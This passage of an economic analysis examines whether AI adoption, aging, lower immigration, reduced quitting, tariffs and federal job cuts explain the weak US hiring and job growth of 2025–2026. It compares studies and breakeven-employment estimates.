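The main weakness of this design is that companies choose whether to adopt AI. A company that had already decided to employ fewer beginners might advertise for an AI specialist as part of the same plan, in which case the advertisement would reflect that decision rather than cause it.

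Hosseini and Lichtinger reply that adopters and other firms showed no significant difference in junior employment in the eight quarters before the first such advertisement. The decline began about two quarters after it and reached 8 percent after eight quarters. The result was the same when they compared firms in the same industry, which should remove most of the effect of over-hiring in technology. Junior employment at adopters also did not respond differently to unexpected changes in interest rates. These findings are good evidence against outside shocks as the cause, but weaker evidence against a planned reorganization, because a firm could draw up the plan and advertise for the specialist in the same month.

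The size of the national effect is also uncertain. If adopters employ about 16 percent of juniors, a 9 percent decline at those firms comes to about 1.4 percent of all junior jobs in the data. The true loss would be smaller if other firms hired some of the people adopters turned away, and larger if firms that never advertised for a specialist also cut junior hiring because their employees were using AI.

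Hosseini and Lichtinger offer an explanation for why companies that adopt AI employ fewer beginners, even though in experiments it usually helps beginners more than experts. Suppose a law firm has ten junior lawyers and a fixed amount of work. If AI takes over a fifth of the juniors' work, the firm needs eight of them. If it also makes them 10 percent faster at the rest, the firm needs about 7.3. If the faster juniors can then take over enough work from senior lawyers to occupy one more junior, the firm needs about 8.3, which is still fewer than ten even though each junior is more productive. The firm might need more than ten if lower costs brought in enough new clients.

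### Studies that find little or no effect

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links Danish surveys about chatbots to official records of earnings and hours. The first version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, surveyed in late 2023 and again in 2024. Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots in some form, and workers said they benefited. But after two years, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent, both for individual workers and for whole workplaces. According to a revised summary of the study, the result also holds for early-career jobs, although people who used AI were more likely to change occupations and do different tasks.

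The results for individual workers are weak evidence about hiring, because people who weren't hired have no hours to record. The workplace results are harder to reconcile with a hiring pause, because if Danish employers using chatbots had cut recruitment sharply, total hours at their workplaces should have fallen relative to others.

The Danish study's earlier end date may explain part of its difference from the American results, since the American gap was still widening in 2026. It can't explain all of it, because Hosseini and Lichtinger found a 9 percent decline after only six quarters. National differences may not fully explain it either. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite Lodefalk and colleagues (2026), who compared jobs within the same employers in Sweden and found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had fallen by about 5.5 percent relative to less exposed ones.

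Yale's Budget Lab has been tracking the US labor market for signs of AI's effects. According to McKinsey Quarterly, the lab has found no clear effect on the economy as a whole, but it considers the growing divergence between younger and older graduates consistent with an effect on people starting their careers. This is close to what the ADP records show. A decline that affects about 1 percent of jobs would be very hard to see in national totals.

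Edlich and Slok (2026) disagree more directly in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the investment firm Apollo. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask the AI model Claude to do. They found that real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent in highly exposed occupations after 2023, while employment did not detectably change. By contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the adjustment occurred in employment, not base pay.

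The employment results may be compatible, because a decline among the youngest workers could disappear in an average over whole occupations. The wage results are harder to reconcile. Edlich and Slok also found the largest effects among service workers and none among top earners, which is surprising if AI is mainly changing office work. But Reyes, studying AI uncertainty, also found that pay fell while employment hardly changed.

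### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published a much larger estimate in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. They estimated that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have had if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report the researchers' conclusion that the gap came from employers not hiring rather than from layoffs.

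White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. That decline makes up less than half of the 1.5 million shortfall from the earlier trend. The other 800,000 are jobs that would have been added if that trend had continued.

The estimate therefore depends heavily on the trend. Suppose white-collar employment would have grown 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI, perhaps because fewer people were reaching working age. Over nearly seven years, that would lower the predicted number by about 2 percent, or roughly 670,000 jobs, and eliminate almost half of the gap. We cannot tell from a simple trend whether such a slowdown was coming.

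The researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole gap, and mention higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring as other possible causes. The Burning Glass Institute's February summary, *Axios Macro* (2026), dates the start of job losses in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services to late 2022. That is too early for AI to have taken over much office work. But these industries' output kept growing, so a simple lack of customers does not explain the losses well.

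Some of the report's evidence is more specific to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average for 2021 to 2026. In the broader economy the share hardly changed. If the average share were 40 percent, a drop of that size would bring it to between 37 and 39 percent. That is a modest change, and the average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022.

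The Burning Glass Institute had made a similar argument in July. *No Country for Young Grads* (Levanon, Sigelman and colleagues, July 2025) attributed graduates' difficulties to structural rather than cyclical forces, the same distinction that Schmid drew. But AI was only part of the explanation, alongside leaner staffing, a reluctance to take risks in hiring, and a growing supply of graduates. Economists at the bank RBC were more cautious. In *Frozen job ladder*, they called it too early to declare a structural break caused by AI, because productivity was growing more slowly than it had when computers and the internet spread.

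### Have employers postponed these hires or given them up?

Low layoffs are consistent both with companies waiting to hire and with AI replacing workers, so the timing of the decline in hiring is more informative. Darling, citing the researcher Will Raderman, objected that the fall in graduates' employment does not match the rollout of AI. Junior hiring was already falling in early 2023, when few companies could have automated much junior work.

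Hosseini and Lichtinger accept that the decline came surprisingly early, and suggest that companies were acting on what they expected AI to do. Hiring and firing are expensive, so a company that expects to automate a job in two years may decide not to fill it now. If so, the early timing, which is the main objection to an AI effect, would be evidence for something like Schmid's pause. They add that the decline may prove temporary if companies have overestimated how soon AI can do the work.

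To support the idea, they cite the sudden rise in talk of AI on companies' calls with investors in late 2022, and prominent firms that publicly blamed AI for changes in hiring in early 2023. But they say they cannot test it directly with their data. The idea also differs a little from what Schmid described, because it involves companies acting on a forecast, while the businesses he described did not yet know which skills they needed.

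The gap has lasted too long to be the result of one short pause. Workers aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 were about 18 to 22 when ChatGPT came out, so almost none of them were in the age group then. If employers had stopped hiring beginners for a year in 2023 and then gone back to normal, most of the people who missed out would have been close to leaving the age group by mid-2026, and the gap should have been closing. Employers must have kept hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs each year. They could still be waiting, if each new model gives them a reason to wait again, but permanent replacement becomes more plausible the longer this continues.

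The kinds of jobs affected also suggest that AI is replacing some workers. Using Anthropic's records of how people use Claude, Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those in which they mostly work with it. Employment of young workers fell in the first kind and was flat or rising in the second, although this pattern is less clear in more recent usage data. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations where people used AI more as a collaborator. A company that was merely confused about AI might hesitate to hire for both kinds of job, while one waiting for automation to improve would hesitate mainly over the first.

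Job postings can help show whether employers are only waiting to hire, because those who are have no reason to change the tasks they advertise. Hosseini and Lichtinger matched 355,013 postings from 1,000 firms to a standard list of tasks. After 2023, tasks that AI can do became less common in postings for junior jobs at firms that had adopted AI, but not in their postings for senior jobs. These firms had apparently decided what AI would do and were hiring people for the remaining tasks.

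Other evidence suggests that skill requirements are changing quickly. Greathouse (2026), in *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice*, cites a 2026 survey by the National Association of Colleges and Employers in which more than a third of entry-level jobs required AI skills, nearly three times the share in fall 2025. The consultants Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, put demand for fluency with AI at 11 times its 2022 level, though it must have started from very little. They also report a fivefold increase in demand for adaptability, which employers may ask for when they do not know what a job will involve.

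It is less clear whether beginners now have to do more senior work. The accounting and consulting firm PwC has called the change in entry-level jobs "seniorization", and *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization.'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes entry-level work becoming something young workers can't get. Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for senior tasks moving into junior postings and found no measurable shift. Employers may be asking for more experience without changing the tasks much, which is easy when hundreds of people apply.

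The changes fit Schmid's account of businesses asking about skills, and the jump in AI requirements came at about the time he said they were asking. But employers can change their requirements without pausing hiring. In a May 2026 St. Louis Fed survey, which TechInformed also reported, 18 percent of firms expected AI to change the skills they needed but not the number of workers.

Postings are also an imperfect record of hiring. Dalton, Kahn and Mueller compared online advertisements with a government survey of vacancies and found that smaller workplaces advertise a smaller share of their openings online, as Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Online job ads can understate small employers' share of hiring opportunities*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that AI may also have led employers to post more jobs that they don't intend to fill. The same problems could affect studies of manufacturing postings,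 such as *AI on the Factory Floor*, which Tito (2026) published for the Federal Reserve.

Comparing companies that use AI with companies that don't could even hide a pause. Suppose a company that uses AI hires 9 percent fewer juniors because AI does some of their work, while a company that has not adopted AI hires 5 percent fewer because it is waiting to see what AI can do. The difference-in-differences estimate of AI's effect would be a drop of only 4 percentage points, because the waiting company is in the comparison group. If every company waited equally, the estimate would be zero.

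## How much of the slowdown comes from aging and lower immigration?

Aging and lower immigration probably explain two-thirds or more of the slowdown in job growth, but only a small part of the slowdown in hiring. By 2026 the American workforce had almost stopped growing, so the economy needed few new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Lower immigration caused most of the sudden change, since retirements had already been slowing the workforce's growth for years. Wages have not risen as they should if a shortage of workers were the only cause, so employers may also want fewer workers, possibly in part because AI is leading some to pause hiring.

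### How to calculate breakeven employment growth

A simple formula gives a rough estimate of breakeven employment growth, the monthly job gain that keeps unemployment steady:

breakeven = monthly growth in the adult population × participation rate × (1 − unemployment rate).

The participation rate is the share of people aged 16 and over who work or are looking for work. Suppose the adult population grows by 100,000 a month, participation is 62 percent and unemployment is 4.4 percent. Then 62,000 of the additional adults want to work, and keeping 95.6 percent of them employed takes about 59,000 jobs:

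100,000 × 0.62 × 0.956 ≈ 59,000.

Retirees still count as adults, so retirement lowers breakeven job growth by reducing participation. The United States has roughly 275 million adults. If retirements lower participation by 0.1 percentage points over a year, about 275,000 fewer people want to work, or 23,000 a month. The economy then needs about 22,000 fewer new jobs each month, and breakeven falls from 59,000 to 37,000.

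Breakeven job growth is much lower for late 2026. In November, participation was 61.8 percent and unemployment was 4.0 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). Murray and Vidangos, two economists at the Federal Reserve in Washington, estimated in *Labor force growth, breakeven employment, and potential GDP growth* (2026) that the adult population would grow by only 0.15 percent in 2026, or about 34,800 people a month. At November's rates, that growth requires about 20,700 new jobs a month. They also expected lower participation to shrink the labor force by 0.11 percent over the year, which lowers that number by about 15,300. Breakeven is therefore about 5,000 jobs a month, which is also their own figure for the last quarter of 2026.

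The fall in unemployment provides a check on estimates of breakeven job growth, the number of new jobs needed each month to keep the unemployment rate steady. Employers added an average of 71,000 jobs a month in the first 11 months of 2026, while the unemployment rate fell from 4.4 to 4.0 percent. In a labor force of about 170 million, that decline means 680,000 fewer unemployed people, or 62,000 a month, so only about 9,000 of the new jobs each month were needed to keep up with labor force growth. Rounding in the unemployment rate could change this estimate by about 15,000 in either direction, but breakeven was clearly far below the 100,000 or more of a few years earlier.

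With breakeven job growth this low, a month of job losses is no longer a reliable sign of trouble. Axios' *The labor market's new norm swings between job gains and losses* (2026) quotes Murray and Vidangos, who say monthly job growth is "almost as likely to be negative as it is to be positive", even when the economy is growing at its full potential. They thought it would not be unusual for losses to reach 100,000 in one or more months of 2026. The government's first estimate for February, a loss of 92,000 jobs, was within that range, as was November's loss of 6,000.

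### Why the estimates differ

Schmid said in January that breakeven employment growth could fall to "somewhere in the vicinity of 50,000" jobs a month, citing his bank's research. But *Declining Immigration and an Aging Population Are Reducing Breakeven Employment Growth* (Mercan, 2025) estimates 77,000 for 2026, or 29,000 with zero net immigration. Its closest estimate to Schmid's figure is 52,000, for 2034.

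Mercan's calculation also depends heavily on population forecasts. His formula puts breakeven for 2026 at 150,000 with the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) January 2024 projections, but at about half that with its September 2025 projections.

Immigration is the hardest part to forecast. The CBO first projected net immigration of 175,000 people a month for 2025, then cut the figure to 34,000, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Breakeven Employment Growth* (2026). For 2026, the St. Louis Fed compared forecasts ranging from a net loss of 77,000 people a month to a net gain of 48,000. These forecasts imply breakeven job growth of 15,000 to 87,000 a month, and the early data pointed toward the lower end.

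Economists also differ in how they treat participation. In a March 2026 Dallas Fed article, *Break-even employment declines as unauthorized immigration outflows continue*, Cheremukhin, Wilson and Zhou estimated breakeven at about −3,000 for the last five months of 2025, which means employers could have cut a few jobs without unemployment rising. When they held participation constant, the estimate rose to about 30,000.

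The Atlanta Fed's figure, as cited in March 2026, was much higher, at about 114,000. At 62 percent participation and 4.4 percent unemployment, this implies that the adult population grows by about 190,000 a month. That is close to the growth Murray and Vidangos estimated for 2025, so the Atlanta Fed may have assumed that the population would keep growing at its recent pace and participation would not fall.

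Later private estimates are in between. *A Somber Equilibrium* (Foran and Palucci, 2026), written for TD Bank in June, put breakeven at 30,000 to 40,000. In August the forecasting firm Oxford Economics put it at about 50,000, according to Allwork.Space's *The U.S. Labor Market Could Slow So Much* (2026).

| Estimate | Period it covers | Breakeven jobs a month | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
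| Mercan, October 2025 | 2026 | 77,000 | CBO population forecast of September 2025 |
| Cheremukhin and colleagues, March 2026 | August to December 2025 | −3,000 | Unauthorized immigrants leaving, participation falling |
| St. Louis Fed, March 2026 | 2026 | 15,000 to 87,000 | Range of immigration forecasts |
| Atlanta Fed, as cited in March 2026 | Early 2026 | 114,000 | Probably faster population growth |
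| Murray and Vidangos, April 2026 | Last quarter of 2026 | 5,000 | Very low population growth, participation falling |
| Foran and Palucci, June 2026 | Mid-2026 | 30,000 to 40,000 | Aging and slower immigration |
| Oxford Economics, August 2026 | Mid-2026 | 50,000 | A shrinking pool of workers |

Better data may not soon show how much of the slowdown comes from aging and lower immigration. The Chicago Fed's *Reading the Labor Market When Population Is a Moving Target* (2026) found that during the immigration surge of 2022 to 2024, the choice of population estimate alone could change estimated breakeven job growth by up to 66,000 jobs a month. The choice had hardly mattered before 2020. An economist who calls job growth of 40,000 a month healthy or weak is therefore relying partly on an uncertain estimate of immigration.

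### Slow aging and a sudden fall in immigration

In the passage on structural change that Reuters quoted on 6 March, Schmid mentioned retiring baby boomers but not immigration. His speeches that month mentioned both. Lower immigration does more than retirements to explain why job growth slowed when it did.

The Federal Reserve's data for Murray and Vidangos's study separate the growth of the labor force into two parts.

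| Contribution to labor force growth (percentage points) | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in the adult population | 1.16 | 0.15 | −1.01 |
| Change in participation | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.08 |
| Total | 1.13 | 0.04 | −1.09 |

More than nine-tenths of the decline came from slower population growth. The numbers of Americans turning 16 and dying change little from year to year, so lower immigration must account for most of that slowdown. Falling labor force participation, which includes the effect of retirements, accounts for the rest of the decline. It was a bigger drag between 2010 and 2014, at about 0.4 points a year, yet job growth was much faster then than in 2025.

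Krugman (2026) makes the same distinction in *Demography, Deportations and the Trump Stall*. He argues that baby boomers have been leaving the workforce for a long time, and that the government's crackdown on immigrants then reduced job growth suddenly. He takes the steady unemployment rate as a sign that slow job growth will last, because unemployment would have risen in an ordinary recession.

Researchers agree that more immigrants left than arrived in 2025, but they disagree on how many. Cheremukhin and colleagues estimated a net outflow of 548,000 unauthorized immigrants. Edelberg, Veuger and Watson (2026), in *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows in 2025 and 2026*, estimated total net migration, legal and unauthorized, at between −10,000 and −295,000. The December update, Brookings' *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows, 2025–2028* (2026), found that total net migration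 would probably be negative again in 2026.

Aging made the fall in immigration matter more because, with many older Americans retiring, the country had come to depend on immigrants for new workers. Mercan found that immigrants accounted for about half of labor force growth, although they made up 19 percent of the labor force.

Employers added an average of 166,000 jobs a month in 2023 and 2024, but only about 17,000 from the middle of 2025, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Monetary Policy in a Slow (to No) Growth Labor Market*. That is a drop of 149,000. Between roughly the same periods, Murray and Vidangos's breakeven estimate fell by 98,000, from about 155,000 to 57,000, which suggests that aging and lower immigration explain about two-thirds of the drop. Cheremukhin and colleagues' estimate with constant participation fell by 130,000 from 2023 to the end of 2025, which would explain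 nearly nine-tenths. If the highest St. Louis Fed estimate were correct, the share would be less than half.

The rest of the slowdown is evidence of weaker demand in 2025. The Chicago Fed found that job growth was below breakeven that year, and the unemployment rate reached 4.6 percent in November, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. By the second quarter of 2026, job growth was above breakeven again.

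### Fewer workers and more patients

Schmid told his Oklahoma City audience on 31 March that the working-age population had shown "virtually zero growth" in 2025, which he said had never happened outside a war or pandemic. The population aged 16 and over grew by 0.85 percent that year in the Federal Reserve data, but Schmid, who didn't define "working-age", was probably leaving out people over 64. If he was, nearly all the growth in the adult population was among people of retirement age.

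Those people need more care as they get older. In Denver on 3 March, Schmid said the economy had added only 181,000 jobs in 2025, while health care and social assistance had added 693,000, according to the Kansas City Fed. So all other industries combined had lost 512,000. He said the share of Americans aged 75 or older had risen by almost 20 percent in five years and would nearly double between 2020 and 2040, to 12 percent.

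Aging therefore affects both the supply of workers and the demand for them. When a 66-year-old nurse retires, a hospital loses a worker, and some years later the nurse may need care there. Schmid said that pay for health care workers was still rising far faster than before the pandemic, because the industry had to attract so many people.

Aging is a good explanation for job growth in health care but a poor one for job losses in other industries. Retirees keep spending, so a bank or software company whose older employees retire still has customers to serve. It should want to replace those employees unless it can produce as much without them. Some workers may have left other industries for better pay in health care, but then those industries would probably have raised wages to compete.

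### Are workers scarce, or is demand weak?

Waller's test uses wages and vacancies to distinguish a shortage of workers from weak demand. In February 2026 it pointed mainly to weak demand, but later data are more mixed.

| Measure | If workers became scarcer | If demand weakened | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage growth | Rises | Slows | Slowed from 3.5 percent in November 2025 to about 3 percent a year later |
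| Openings as a share of all jobs | Rises | Falls | Fell to 4.0 percent in December 2025, then rose to 4.6 percent by October 2026 |
| Unemployment rate | Steady or falls | Rises | Rose to 4.6 percent in November 2025, then fell to 4.0 percent a year later |

The wage figures favor weak demand as the explanation. WBHM's *The U.S. added just 64,000 jobs in November* reported wage growth of 3.5 percent for 2025 and said wage gains were already slowing. Schmid put wage growth at around 3 percent in November 2026, and PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) described that month's wage growth as weak. If many of the immigrants who left had low-paid jobs, their departure would have raised average pay, so the underlying slowdown in wage growth may have been larger.

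*White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) shows that the job openings rate ended 2025 at its lowest level since at least the start of 2021, which fits weak demand for workers. Openings then rose, reaching about 7.7 million by October 2026. In November, 6.9 million people were unemployed, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). Together, these figures give about 1.1 openings for each unemployed person.

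Rising vacancies and falling unemployment could mean that workers had become scarcer or that demand was recovering. October's openings suggest recovering demand, because finance and professional services led the increase. A shortage caused by deportations would more likely appear first on farms and building sites.

Labor supply and demand were probably both weak in 2025, and demand then picked up somewhat while supply stayed low. Weak supply explains why unemployment remained low despite slow job growth, and weak demand explains why employers did not have to raise pay much.

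*Model Perspectives on Supply and Demand Factors behind a Soft Labor Market* (Cascaldi-Garcia and Morales-Jiménez, 2026), an earlier study, attributed more of the slowdown to supply. It turned the wage test into a statistical model. When job growth and inflation-adjusted wage growth fall together, the model attributes the change to demand. When job growth falls and wage growth rises, it attributes the change to supply. Demand began to slow job growth in the spring of 2025, but wage growth then stopped slowing while job growth continued to fall, so the model attributed most of the year's decline to supply. The data end in August 2025, before much of the later slowdown in wage growth.

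Their second, more detailed model also pointed to supply, but it did so because it counts unexpectedly strong productivity as a supply factor. Companies that can produce more per worker need fewer workers. If AI let a company do without new employees, this model could count the missing jobs as a change in supply. A company that was only pausing hiring would not get that productivity gain, so its missing jobs would look more like weak demand.

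The test is also weak because immigrants are customers as well as workers. When a family leaves the country, local shops lose sales and may need fewer staff, so wages may not rise even though there are fewer workers.

Low participation is also partly a result of weak hiring. The Dallas Fed notes that participation tends to fall after the labor market cools. November's rate of 61.8 percent was half a percentage point below the rate Mercan had assumed for 2026, a difference of about 1.4 million people. Some had probably retired, but others may have given up looking for work. If an AI pause discourages a graduate from applying for jobs, that graduate leaves the labor force and breakeven falls, so weak demand for workers appears in the statistics as reduced supply.

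Employment among people aged 25 to 54 suggests that this has not happened on a large scale. Employ America's *Estimating Implied Breakeven Nonfarm Payroll Growth Using the Household Survey* reports that 80.7 percent of them had jobs in March 2026, the same as the 2024 average. Krugman gives 80.4 percent for July. But this age group excludes most new graduates, whose hiring has fallen most in jobs exposed to AI.

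### Do retirements make it easier to pause hiring?

Slower growth in the workforce explains much less of the fall in hiring than of the fall in job growth. In October 2026 employers hired 5.365 million people, or 3.4 percent of all employees, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). Most of these hires replaced people who had left. If the job growth needed to keep unemployment steady fell from 155,000 a month to 5,000, employers would need to hire 150,000 fewer people a month, which would lower the hires rate by about 0.1 percentage points. The rate has fallen by much more than that since 2022. Older workers also change jobs less often than younger ones, so aging may have reduced hiring a little further.

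When a company shrinks without layoffs, most of the openings it leaves unfilled come from people quitting rather than retiring, though retirements are also a natural time for managers to ask what skills they need next. In September 2026, 5.3 million people left their jobs, of whom 3.4 million quit and 1.6 million were laid off or discharged, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026). The remaining 300,000 or so include retirements. At those rates, a company with 1,000 employees that stopped hiring would lose about 22 people a month to quits and at most two to retirement.

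Retirements matter more than quits for the unemployment rate, because retirees leave the labor force while people who quit usually take another job. If 100 people retire and their employers leave the jobs empty, there are 100 fewer jobs but also 100 fewer workers. But when the labor force is hardly growing, about as many people enter it as leave it, so 100 graduates may be looking for work just as those 100 jobs disappear. A breakeven near zero means that the total number of jobs doesn't have to grow to keep unemployment steady, but employers still have to replace the people who leave.

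A shrinking supply of workers also makes a pause riskier. The hypothetical firm that postponed hiring an analyst expected recruitment and training to cost the same $30,000 a year later. If a shortage raised that cost to $45,000, waiting would be worth 0.5 × ($60,000 − $45,000) = $7,500, less than the $10,000 the firm would gain by hiring now. The firm should stop waiting once it expects the cost to exceed $40,000. The labor shortage in Schmid's remark therefore weakens the case for the pause he describes, because a company that expects workers to become scarce has less reason to wait. But with wages growing by only about 3 percent a year, few companies outside health care had much reason to hurry.

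## What else has held hiring back, and has hiring recovered?

By the fall of 2026, American employers were hiring at about the same pace as in 2024, which was faster than in the winter when Schmid spoke but far slower than in 2022. The largest cause unrelated to AI is probably that fewer people are quitting, so employers have fewer jobs to refill. Tariffs and federal job cuts coincided with the weak job growth in 2025, but the war with Iran began too late to explain much. A pause in hiring because of AI may also have contributed. Employers on the East Coast described something similar in early 2026, although most said they would need calmer government policy and faster growth before hiring again.

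### The record since 2022

In 2022, businesses were still rebuilding after the pandemic and competing hard for workers. A chart by Irwin shows that the share of jobs that were vacant peaked in March 2022 and fell until December 2025.

| Measure | 2022 | 2025 | Latest figure, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires rate | A little over 4% | 3.3% | 3.4% (October) |
| Openings as a share of all jobs | 7.5% at the March peak | 4.3% | 4.6% (October) |
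| Layoff rate | About 1% | About 1% | 1.0% (October) |
| Jobs added per month | Almost 400,000 | About 10,000 | 71,000 (January to November) |
| Unemployment rate | About 3.6% | 4.5% in November | 4.0% (November) |

The 2025 job market looks weaker after revisions than it did at the time. On 6 March 2026, the government revised December's figure, which cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 181,000 to about 116,000. Reuters reported that the government also lowered its figures for job openings and turnover in nearly every month of 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of hires in January 2025 by 2.5 percent, which lowers the hires rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

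Monthly job growth is much less reliable. The bureau first estimated September 2026's gain at 29,000, then revised it to 60,000, and then to 3,000. The last figure appears in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which republishes official data. The report lists unemployment in November 2025 as 4.5 percent, although the bureau originally published 4.6. There is no unemployment rate for October 2025 because of a 43-day government shutdown, which Fortune (2025) said had "made a mess" of the statistics.

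Employers hired 63.0 million people in 2025, 1.5 million fewer than in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Monthly hires averaged about 5.4 million in 2024 and 5.25 million in 2025. They were only 4.8 million in February, according to the Bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). By September they had recovered to 5.5 million, a figure the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) had revised upward, and in October they were 5.4 million.

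Job growth has improved more clearly than hiring, rising from about 10,000 jobs a month in 2025 to 71,000 in 2026. But the extra 61,000 jobs a month equal only about 0.04 percent of all employees, too few to visibly change the hires rate. Job growth can therefore recover while job seekers notice hardly any change.

On 6 March 2026, the day of Schmid's remark about hiring, the St. Louis Fed's *Flash Report* (2026) examined why unemployment rose in February. Unemployed people finding jobs lowered the unemployment rate by 0.99 percentage points that month, compared with an average of 1.09 points over the past year. People losing or leaving jobs raised it by 0.95 points, slightly less than usual. If the unemployed had found work at the average pace, the rate would have risen by only about 0.02 points instead of 0.12, a difference of roughly 170,000 people.

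A hiring pause would have this effect whatever its cause. The drop may also have been brief, since job finding over the three months to February was close to its yearly average.

The St. Louis Fed dates the start of the low-hire, low-fire labor market to July 2024. The broad tariffs, the federal job cuts and the war all came later, so they could have prolonged the slowdown but not started it.

### Labor hoarding and fewer people quitting

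In January 2026, Schmid cited the labor hoarding of 2022 and 2023. It could have slowed hiring from 2024, because by then the worst labor shortages had passed and companies had more staff than they needed. The effect should be strongest in industries that had struggled to find workers, such as hotels and restaurants. Hires in leisure and hospitality did fall, from 946,000 in July 2025 to 885,000 a year later, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), and openings fell by almost a fifth.

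But a surplus of workers does not last long once a company stops hiring. If a company has 110 employees and needs 100, and 2 percent quit each month, it will reach 100 in about five months. Labor hoarding could explain weak hiring in 2026 only if companies had used up their surplus very slowly, replacing most of the people who left. In that case, it would have reduced hiring just a little.

National figures also suggest that labor hoarding can explain a good deal of the weakness in job growth but very little of the fall in hiring. Industries other than health care and social assistance lost somewhat more than half a million jobs in 2025, less than half a percent of their workforce. Even if all of those losses came from companies reducing their surplus staff, that would have lowered hiring by only about 50,000 people a month, or 0.03 percentage points of the hires rate.

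The drop in quitting can explain much more. In 2022, nearly 3 percent of employees quit in a typical month. The rate fell to 1.8 percent in October 2025, its lowest since May 2020, according to the first estimate in ZipRecruiter's *October Job Openings Rise, Hinting at a Labor Market Rebound*. It had risen to 2.1 percent by October 2026. Since 2022, the quit rate has fallen almost as much as the hires rate. Less quitting should reduce hiring most where turnover is normally high, as in restaurants and shops.

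Low quitting doesn't rule out AI as a cause of the slowdown. Most people quit when they have found another job, so low quitting is partly a result of weak hiring. Suppose an insurance company replaces a retiring manager with someone from a bank, the bank replaces that person with someone from a small accounting firm, and the accounting firm hires a graduate. One retirement has led to three hires and two quits. If the insurance company leaves the job empty while it thinks about AI, none of the three hires happens, even if the bank and the accounting firm have no doubts about AI.

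A small number of hiring pauses due to AI could therefore reduce hiring by more than employer surveys suggest. So could a pause over tariffs or a cut in the federal workforce.

ZipRecruiter also reported that "other separations", a category that includes retirements, were down 8.9 percent from a year earlier in October 2025, which would seem to conflict with Schmid's account of baby boomers leaving. But the bureau later lowered its January 2025 estimate for the category by 13.6 percent, so these figures aren't a reliable guide to whether retirements have risen or fallen.

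### Tariffs and federal job cuts

The United States imposed broad tariffs in April 2025. If they held back hiring, the effect should be clearest in manufacturing, which buys imported parts and sells abroad, and to some extent in wholesale trade and warehousing. The timing fits well, because manufacturing began losing jobs in May. November was the seventh month of losses in a row, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Labor Participation Edges Higher as Employment Ratios Slip*.

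Manufacturing then recovered, adding 101,000 jobs between December 2025 and October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A Supreme Court ruling had lowered the tariffs that some companies paid, which may have helped. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that heavy investment in AI was also supporting factory jobs. An industry can gain workers because other companies are building data centers, even if its own managers are still unsure what to do about tariffs.

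Federal job cuts showed up suddenly in the employment figures for October 2025. Many government employees had accepted an offer early that year to resign later, and most of those departures entered the statistics in October. Federal employment fell by 162,000 that month, according to American Banker's *Economy adds 64,000 jobs after October drop; Unemployment up*. Total employment that month fell by 105,000 in the first estimate and by 140,000 in the current one.

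Gould (2025), in *Federal layoffs trigger a sharp slowdown in job growth*, calculated that employers added an average of 17,000 jobs a month over the six months to November 2025. Without October's federal losses, the average would have been 44,000, still far below the average of 166,000 in 2023 and 2024. Private employers added just 13,000 jobs in October, so federal cuts were not the only reason job growth was weak that month.

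The cuts can explain even less of the slowdown in hiring. The federal government hired about 25,000 people in July 2025, less than half a percent of all hires that month. If it had stopped hiring entirely, the national hires rate would have fallen by no more than 0.02 percentage points. Contractors and shops that depend on federal workers may have cut back too, but that effect should be concentrated around Washington. Companies there did report flat or slowing business in early 2026, while companies in Virginia and the Carolinas were becoming more optimistic.

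### The war and interest rates

The conflict with Iran began shortly before Schmid's remark and revived uncertainty that had started to fade. Higher oil prices should hurt airlines, trucking companies and restaurants, and encourage oil producers to hire. In April the Beige Book reported that many firms were taking a wait-and-see attitude because of the war, and that demand for temporary workers had increased in several Districts.

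Yet employers added 214,000 jobs in March and 148,000 in April, which were among the year's best months for job growth. Part of March's gain was probably a rebound from February's strike and bad weather. Temporary workers count as employees, so total employment could have risen even while companies avoided permanent hires. In the weeks before the Fed's late-April meeting, the Richmond Fed heard that the conflict had had a limited impact on businesses.

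The industry figures show little sign of a large effect from the war either. Transportation and warehousing gained 104,000 jobs between February and October, although couriers and messengers accounted for 71,000 of them. Employment in mining and logging, which includes oil production, hardly changed in the three months to October. The war probably made some employers more cautious in the spring, but it can't explain a slowdown that began almost two years earlier.

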